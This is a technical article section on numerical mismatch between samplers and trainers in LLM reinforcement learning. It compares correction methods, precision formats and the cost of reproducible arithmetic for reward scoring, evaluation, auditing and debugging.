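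A poorly chosen correction can do more damage than the mismatch. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K and averaged each model's accuracy across five maths benchmarks. Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B averaged 28.9 per cent before training and 31.0 after training without a correction. Truncating the importance weights at 2 gave 31.4, but truncating them at 1.13 gave 8.9.

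They argue that a fixed limit treats tokens unfairly. The weight can be written as

weight = p + (1 − p) × e^d

where p is the trainer's probability and d is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for the token. Suppose the trainer's odds are twice the sampler's, so e^d = 2. The weight is 1.9 for a token with p = 0.1 but only 1.01 for one with p = 0.99, although the two programs disagree equally in both cases. A fixed limit therefore acts mostly on tokens about which the model is unsure. Yu, Zhao and colleagues found that d hardly depends on p, so they limit d instead, which gives

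adjusted weight = min(weight, 1 + 2.3 × (1 − p))

The limit is 3.07 for the uncertain token and 1.023 for the confident one. This raised the average to 34.8 per cent for the Qwen1.5 model. The gains over no correction were 1.3 points for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 1.6 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Rounding also affects the correction. Programs store the log-probabilities with a resolution of about 0.005, but for very confident tokens the correction's limit is closer to 1 than that, so the correction cuts weights because of rounding. Yu, Zhao and colleagues had to set a minimum for 1 − p to prevent this. Without that minimum, the average fell to 29.0, lower than with no correction.

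Score centering removes the leftover push without weights. Here, a "score" is the direction in which an update would move the policy to make a token more likely, not a reward score. At each position, the program subtracts the average direction over the tokens the sampler might have chosen. In the example, it subtracts the push of 0.01 towards A, so nothing remains, whatever the advantage. The method needs the sampler's probabilities for many tokens besides the chosen one, and Li, Zhou and Lan use the 128 most likely.

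Neither centering nor token weights change which texts the sampler writes, so neither fixes the problem with "Let". Qi and colleagues also object that all corrections train the policy to do well under the trainer's arithmetic, although users will get responses from a sampler. The accuracy of 95 per cent may partly reflect this gap, but slow learning could also explain it. Bit-for-bit agreement removes the gap only if the developer later serves the model with the same arithmetic.

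### FP16 instead of BF16

Qi and colleagues prefer to reduce the error by running both the sampler and the trainer in FP16, whose rounding steps are eight times finer than BF16's. Developers usually avoid FP16 because it can't store numbers above about 65,000 and it rounds very small gradients to zero. The standard solution for small gradients is to multiply the loss by a large factor before computing the gradients, then divide the gradients by the same factor before updating the weights.

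With FP16, the mismatch over whole responses was about 24 times smaller, although rounding errors are only eight times smaller. The one-sided part of the mismatch shrinks with the square of the error, so if every per-token error is eight times smaller, that part should be about 64 times smaller. An overall reduction between 8 and 64 times therefore makes sense.

On the 1,460 problems, plain importance weighting in FP16 reached 99 per cent, and several other methods did about equally well. In FP16, training was also more stable for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and the reward rose faster for a dense 14-billion-parameter model. A 3-billion-parameter model from another family became unstable after about 150 steps in BF16 but not in FP16. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about the same in BF16, FP16 and FP32, so FP16 did not simply make the model better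 at maths.

FP16 doesn't make the sampler and trainer agree bit for bit, so these runs show that a small enough mismatch can be harmless. In another of their tests, training was also stable with the trainer in BF16 and only the sampler in FP32, although the two programs still rounded differently.

The benefit was smaller in two other studies, in which the BF16 runs did not collapse. *Relax* compares FP16 with BF16 in GRPO training of Qwen3-4B. FP16 made the average error almost eight times smaller and reached a positive reward after about 15 steps, compared with 30 for BF16, but the final rewards differed by less than 0.03. Yu, Zhao and colleagues found that FP16 improved their three averages by only 0.03 to 0.27 points over uncorrected BF16.

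### Numerical error and outdated weights

Many training systems have a second source of mismatch, which identical arithmetic can't remove. To save time, the sampler keeps writing responses while the trainer updates the weights, so the sampler's weights are one or more steps old.

Li, Zhou and Lan separate the two sources with one extra calculation, in which the trainer computes each token's probability using the sampler's old weights:

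error = (log p_new − log p_old) + (log p_old − log q)

Here p_new and p_old are the trainer's probabilities with the new and old weights, and q is the sampler's probability. The first bracket contains only the effect of outdated weights, and the second contains only the numerical error.

They trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B for 40 steps on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. To get a large numerical error, they ran the sampler in FP8, an 8-bit format. The error stayed nearly constant at about 0.02 nats per token throughout training, about 25 times the error that Yu, Wang and colleagues measured with BF16 on a different model.

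To judge the harm, the researchers measured how far the trained models were from models produced by ordinary BF16 training. They compared this distance with the noise floor, the typical distance between two independently trained BF16 models. Without a correction, the smaller model's distance was almost 13 times the noise floor, and it solved 26.4 per cent of the test puzzles, compared with 46.5 per cent after ordinary training. Either importance weighting or score centering kept the distance at the noise floor, and with score centering the model also solved 46.5 per cent of the puzzles.

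Outdated weights were much harder to correct for. When the sampler kept its initial weights, the difference grew a hundredfold over the 40 steps. A biased update moves the trainer further from the sampler, which makes the next update more biased. With score centering, the final distance was 32 times the noise floor. On the larger model, importance weighting worked until step 11, when the weights became so uneven that the batch's effective size fell below half its actual size. Accuracy then fell to 0.5 per cent, compared with 33.4 per cent before training. The paper's own method centres the numerical error, limits the ratio for the outdated weights, and copies the new weights to the sampler when the effective size falls below half. It reached 51.9 per cent, compared with 57.6 per cent for ordinary training.

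These results support correcting the numerical error, but they can't show that correction works as well as making the sampler and trainer agree bit for bit. The reference models came from vLLM in BF16, so they already contained the mismatch that Zhong and Zhu and their colleagues blame for collapse. The responses also had at most 377 tokens, so a one-sided error had few tokens over which to add up, and Li, Zhou and Lan kept the runs short to measure them before any collapse.

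The numerical error can also grow during training. In Zhu and colleagues' unmodified run, the mismatch between sampler and trainer grew sharply around the collapse. Both used the same weights for every batch, so the growth had to come from the arithmetic. A correction tested while the error is constant may fail once it grows.

### Why some runs collapse and others don't

The studies disagree about how dangerous ordinary BF16 mismatch is. The table shows what happened without a correction.

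| Study | Model size | Runs per method | Result of ordinary BF16 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, REINFORCE | 30 billion | 1 | Got worse after step 280 |
| Zhong and colleagues, GRPO | 1.7 billion | 3 | Got worse within 650 steps |
| Zhu and colleagues | 30 billion | 1 | Collapsed after step 224 |
| Qi and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 1 in each of two programs | Collapsed |
| Yu, Zhao and colleagues | Three models, up to 30 billion | 3 | Ended slightly above the starting model |
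| Li, Zhou and Lan | 0.6 and 1.7 billion | 3 | No collapse in 40 steps |
| *Relax* | 4 billion | 1 | Ended level with FP16 |

Model size doesn't explain which training runs collapse, since some small and some large models collapsed and others of each size didn't. Changes in routing give mixture-of-experts models more extreme errors. But Yu, Zhao and colleagues trained three such models without a collapse, while dense models with fewer than 2 billion parameters collapsed in other work.

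The lengths of the training runs and the responses fit the results better. The 30-billion-parameter runs that collapsed did so after more than 200 steps, with responses of up to 20,480 tokens. GSM8K and Countdown have much shorter solutions, so the one-sided error has fewer tokens over which to accumulate. But long runs don't always collapse. *Relax* also reports training a 30-billion-parameter model on questions about videos for more than 2,000 steps, during which its reward rose from about 0.75 to 0.93. The system's sampler and trainer did not match bit for bit, though it supports routing replay, which may have helped.

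The evidence from large models comes from very few runs. Between them, Zhong and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues trained five 30-billion-parameter models from start to finish. The three models trained with a mismatch between sampler and trainer got worse, including the one with truncated weights, and the two trained with bit-for-bit agreement did not. If three of the five had failed for reasons unrelated to the mismatch, there would still be a one in ten chance that they were the three mismatched models. The two studies also aren't fully independent, because Zhu and colleagues used the same recipe and training problems as Zhong and colleagues. The GRPO results on the small model are more reliable, because Zhong and colleagues repeated them with three random seeds, on a second set of problems and on a Llama model.

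Yu, Wang and colleagues increased the mismatch between sampler and trainer until training failed. Two reinforcement learning methods failed at about 12 and 60 times the ordinary BF16 level, which suggests a comfortable margin for their 7-billion-parameter model. Distillation, in which a student model writes responses and a teacher model grades every token, tolerated more than 200 times that level. Once the student matches the teacher, the teacher's grades are zero for every token, so it doesn't matter which program chose the tokens. In reinforcement learning, a correct response keeps its reward however good the policy is, and the resulting updates cancel only if the sampler chooses tokens exactly as the trainer would. The mismatch a run can tolerate therefore depends on the training method as well as the arithmetic.

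Interest in bit-for-bit agreement is nevertheless growing. Zhu and colleagues cite a recipe that vLLM's developers published in October 2026 for bitwise-consistent training of DeepSeek-V4. Developers can also match the sampler and trainer just to test whether mismatch is causing a problem. Zhong and colleagues recommend a zero-mismatch run as a reference for choosing a correction's limits, which developers otherwise set by trial and error.

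Another possible remedy is to lower the learning rate, which makes every update smaller. Yu, Zhao and colleagues mention work in which reducing it during training prevented instability. Smaller updates average out random errors over more batches, but they shrink one-sided errors only as much as they shrink the useful part of the update. Li, Zhou and Lan found that halving the learning rate with an outdated sampler only slowed the process down, and that the results depended on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. If numerical mismatch behaves similarly, a run that collapses at step 224 might get past step 300 at half the learning rate and still collapse by step 450. A fair test would therefore have to continue until both runs had learned the same amount. Neither of the 30-billion-parameter comparisons reports a run at a lower learning rate.

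## What reproducible arithmetic costs and when it pays

Published measurements of reproducible arithmetic range from no slowdown to running times about eleven times as long, and both extremes come from the same study. Zhu and colleagues found that a reinforcement learning step on 64 GPUs took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long with UniMatch as with the unmodified programs. With VeXact, which makes the sampler and trainer add numbers in the same order, it took 7.31 to 10.88 times as long.

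Most of the other measurements come from servers that generate text. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) timed a server that they had proved deterministic with automatic verification tools, rather than relying on tests alone. No one appears to have published measurements for a batch-invariant reward model.

| Source | Method | Hardware and workload | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
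| Thinking Machines Lab | Batch-invariant vLLM, first version | One GPU, Qwen3-8B, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens | Default vLLM, 26 seconds | 55 seconds, then 42 with a better attention kernel |
| LMSYS | SGLang's deterministic mode | H200, Qwen3-8B, 256 requests | Default SGLang | 34% more time on average |
| *LLM-42* | SGLang's deterministic mode | H100, Llama-3.1-8B, 11 requests, one of them deterministic | Default SGLang, 931 tokens per second | 415 tokens per second, a fall the paper gives as 56% |
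| Zhao and colleagues | vLLM's batch-invariant mode | GPU type not stated, three large models | Default vLLM | Up to 74% lower throughput |
| Zhao and colleagues | CoRun, which pads batches to one size | The same | vLLM's batch-invariant mode | 15–324% higher throughput |
| Qin and colleagues | Vosti | H200, generation in batches of four | vLLM's batch-invariant modes | 1.36–3.19 times the throughput |
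| NVIDIA | Sums that match on every GPU | H200, large arrays | Less strict sums | 20–30% more time |
| Zhu and colleagues | VeXact | 64 H20s, whole training steps, models of about 30 billion parameters | Unmodified programs | 7.31–10.88 times as long |
| Zhu and colleagues | UniMatch | The same | Unmodified programs | 0.98–1.04 times as long |
| Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty | FP32 throughout | Rough estimate, without timings | 16-bit formats | About twice the memory and compute |

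### Why the figures can't be ranked

Some of these percentages measure extra time and others measure lost throughput. A job that takes 34 per cent longer loses only 26 per cent of its throughput. *LLM-42* also reports that SGLang's deterministic mode lost 24 to 36 per cent of its throughput on large sets of requests, which means it took 32 to 56 per cent longer. Thinking Machines Lab's final time of 42 seconds is 61.5 per cent longer than 26 seconds, which is a 38 per cent loss of throughput, but *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* gives the loss of throughput as 61.5 per cent.

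The slowdown from the same kernels can vary widely. Thinking Machines Lab found that its batch-invariant matrix multiplication was about 20 per cent slower than Nvidia's library. *LLM-42* tested the lab's kernels on one of Llama-3.1-8B's matrices and found that peak speed was 63 per cent lower. The GPU and the size of the matrices both affect how much speed a kernel gains when it can choose how to split the work.

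The slowdown also depends on server load. In *LLM-42*'s tests with 12 requests arriving per second, deterministic mode raised SGLang's median response time from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds. At 18 requests per second, it rose from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds, because a slower server also builds up a longer queue. Padding is instead inefficient when there are few requests. CoRun works well when most of its 256 places hold real requests, but with only one active request, it became slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode once it padded the batch to more than 64 places.

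Some comparisons depend on a weak baseline or on limits unrelated to the order of addition. On one workload, CoRun was faster than ordinary vLLM because vLLM kept mixing new prompts with requests already generating text, which stopped it from using a faster way of launching kernels. VeXact's sampler can't divide a model among GPUs, which accounts for part of its sevenfold to elevenfold slowdown. Nvidia's figure covers a single sum, which might be a tiny part of the work in a training step. SGLang's average leaves out the slowest of the three attention kernels that LMSYS tested. Jobs using that kernel took 45 to 55 per cent longer. Papers that propose a faster alternative report the largest slowdowns.

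Even in deterministic mode, a developer may not get identical bits. Qin and colleagues compared the token scores of the same texts in different batches. With Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes matched in all 296 comparisons. With Gemma3-4B, using the FlashAttention-3 kernel, vLLM matched in only 193 and SGLang in 206. Some of Gemma's layers use only a limited stretch of the preceding text. Whether FlashAttention-3 has to enforce that limit depends on the longest text in the batch, and enforcing it changes how the kernel divides the sum. Vosti matched in every comparison on both models, but it runs on only one GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models.

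Reward models read text but don't generate it, so reading speed matters most for them. Vosti generates faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes but reads more slowly, so vLLM is probably the better choice for reward scoring. The estimate for FP32 may also be too low for reward scoring. Generating text mostly requires moving the model's weights through memory, which takes about twice as long in FP32 because each weight is twice as large as in 16-bit formats. Reading a long response requires much more arithmetic per weight, and tensor cores multiply 16-bit numbers far more than twice as fast as GPUs multiply full FP32 numbers.

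Prices are also falling. SGLang's 34 per cent dates from September 2025, and Xin and colleagues reported a far smaller slowdown in November 2026.

### A budget for reward scoring

If the stages of a training step run one after another, slowing down one of them adds

growth of the step = share of the step × (slowdown − 1)

Suppose reward scoring takes 5 per cent of training time, generation 85 per cent and the policy update 10 per cent. Thinking Machines Lab's timings of 42 and 26 seconds give a slowdown of about 1.6 times for reproducible arithmetic.

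| Part that becomes 1.6 times slower | Assumed share | Growth of the whole step |
|---|---|---|
| Reward scoring | 5% | 3% |
| Policy update | 10% | 6% |
| Generation | 85% | 51% |

On a training run that costs $100,000, reproducible reward scores would add $3,000, and reproducible generation $51,000.

The assumed shares are close to the best available measurement. Pulipaka and colleagues did not measure the shares themselves, but they cite a study of an RLHF system in which generation took over 85 per cent of the training step and the update about 10 per cent. That left about 5 per cent for reward scoring and everything else, so the assumed 5 per cent for scoring alone is probably too high for that system, though other systems may differ.

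The 1.6-fold slowdown is less certain for reward scoring, because it was measured on generating text rather than reading it. In a test by Zhao and colleagues with Qwen3-235B, vLLM took about 20 seconds to read all the prompts in default mode and 40 in batch-invariant mode. The server was also generating answers during that time, so this is only a rough guide to reading speed. If reward scoring took twice as long, the step would grow by 5 per cent instead of 3.

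On Pulipaka and colleagues' laptop GPU, scoring every response alone with ordinary kernels took 1.35 times as long as batching by length and would add less than 2 per cent to the step. The slowdown would probably be larger on a data-centre GPU, because a single response leaves more of it idle. Padding every batch to one fixed length took over five times as long as batching by length and would add about 22 per cent. The choice of software can matter more than how responses are batched. Compiling the reward model with PyTorch's compiler cut the median scoring time from 57 to 19 milliseconds, although the developer would have to check the compiled model for drift again.

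The time budget changes greatly if a judge that writes out its reasons replaces the reward model. If the judge is as large as the policy and writes as many tokens, judging takes as long as generation and makes up 47 per cent of the now longer step. Making judging take 1.6 times as long then adds 28 per cent to the step's duration.

### What else the money could buy

A score can be reproduced bit for bit and still be wrong. Qin and colleagues point out that a server returning zero for every score would be deterministic. A reward model that cuts off long responses can be just as consistent.

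If a developer only wants a better estimate of a model's average score, scoring more items is a better use of extra computation than switching to a reproducible mode. Suppose the developer has scored 1,000 test items and can use 60 per cent more computation. Scoring 600 new items would reduce the standard error from the choice of items by 21 per cent, whereas a reproducible mode would leave the uncertainty of the average score unchanged.

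The developer could instead have a second judge score 600 of the items. This can expose mistakes that a single judge makes consistently, which more items or reproducible arithmetic would not reveal. Judges' scores can also differ widely, as they did on ListQA.

Scoring 50 items again in batches of different shapes would measure the standard deviation of the drift to within 10 per cent, if the errors are independent and roughly normal. Using 600 items would measure it to within about 3 per cent, which is more precision than anyone is likely to need. Rescoring 50 items takes little compute, so a developer can do it whenever the model, hardware or software changes.

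Rescoring only the pairs with nearly equal scores is the way to stabilise a reward model's labels with the least extra computation. With a tie band of 0.0625 and margins like those estimated for the stronger model in the RewardBench case, about 11 of 1,000 pairs would need rescoring. Even if scoring a response alone took ten times as long as scoring it in a batch, rescoring these pairs would add only 11 per cent to the scoring time.

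For judges that write out their reasons, how much time selective checking saves depends on how many requests must be deterministic. LLM-42's server generated 911 tokens per second when one request in 11 had to be deterministic, compared with 931 when none did. The evidence is mixed when every request must be deterministic. In *LLM-42*'s offline tests, the system was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on all but one workload, where it was 6 per cent slower. Zhao and colleagues, however, found it slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. In their tests, it discarded 18 per cent of the tokens it generated with Qwen3-8B and 45 per cent with the mixture-of-experts Qwen3-30B-A3B, perhaps because of changes in routing. A developer with a mixture-of-experts judge should therefore time selective checking against a batch-invariant mode before choosing it.

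### Which uses justify the cost

Full reproducibility is hard to justify for scoring preference data, because rounding should flip few labels. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs with the same margins as above, a developer could rescore about 1,100 close pairs or drop them. The money this saves would be better spent on checking labels. The exception would be a measured drift that favours long or short responses, because more data would not remove it.

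Suppose a developer will release a model only if it refuses at least 99 per cent of 1,000 harmful requests. The model would pass with 990 refusals but fail with 989, so one changed result can decide the outcome. If a borderline model has an even chance of passing each run, it has a 94 per cent chance of passing at least once in four runs. Reproducible arithmetic prevents the developer from rerunning the same test until the rounding happens to be favourable.

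Running a test in deterministic mode also adds little computing time, because a test is tiny compared with training. At the speeds in *LLM-42*'s test with 11 requests, generating 1,000 answers of 500 tokens would take about 20 minutes in deterministic mode instead of 9. But sampling error from the choice of 1,000 requests alone gives the refusal rate a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. A reproducible score of 990 refusals is therefore weak evidence that the model would refuse 99 per cent of all such requests. The developer should still use more requests, or set the pass mark higher than the level the model has to reach.

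Two models have different weights, so their rounding errors differ and don't cancel out in a comparison, even if the kernels add in the same order. If a few flipped results could reverse the lead, the developer needs more questions, or repeated answers in different batches, before naming a winner. Reproducible arithmetic is much more useful for checking that a software change hasn't affected one model's scores.

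Even very slow methods can be worthwhile for debugging a failed run, because the developer has to repeat only part of it. Suppose training collapses at step 225 and the developer restarts from a checkpoint at step 200. At VeXact's slowest, repeating those 25 steps takes as long as 272 ordinary steps, while a full run of 300 steps would take as long as 3,264. If the rerun doesn't collapse, the mismatch between sampler and trainer is a likely cause, though one rerun can't rule out chance.

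Switching on deterministic mode after a run fails won't reproduce the failure exactly, because the new kernels add numbers in a different order from those in the failed run. The developer has to use reproducible arithmetic from the start, in training as well as in the sampler. To make two GRPO runs produce identical curves, LMSYS also had to use an older version of FlashAttention for computing gradients and fix the order in which GPUs combine their results. LMSYS recommends SGLang's deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

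**Auditing a published result.** An auditor who can reproduce scores exactly can check a random sample instead of repeating the whole evaluation. If someone has altered 1 per cent of the scores, rescoring 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered score. The publisher may not need slower kernels if it has recorded what an exact replay requires. The audit is possible only with open-weight models or the provider's cooperation, and it checks only whether the publisher reported the computation honestly. The auditor still has to judge whether the test measures anything useful.

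**Large-scale training.** UniMatch's overhead is at most 4 per cent. At that level, preventing the mismatch is worthwhile if it removes more than a 4 per cent chance of losing a whole run. If the developer can restart from a checkpoint, so that a collapse wastes only the last quarter of the run, it must remove more than a 16 per cent chance of collapse. The combined corrections that Zhu and colleagues tested also prevented a collapse, but they made each step 35 to 47 per cent longer. VeXact needs too much compute for routine use, since even its lowest requirement would be enough for seven ordinary runs.

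These calculations leave out the work of adopting UniMatch. UniMatch has about 43,000 lines of code for one generation of Nvidia GPUs, and a model with a new kind of layer may need new kernels in both the sampler and the trainer. With UniMatch, the trainer's peak memory rose by 21 to 34 per cent in one long training step. A laboratory that trains many similar models can spread this effort over all of them. For a single short run that has shown no sign of instability, monitoring the mismatch between sampler and trainer and keeping frequent checkpoints are probably enough.
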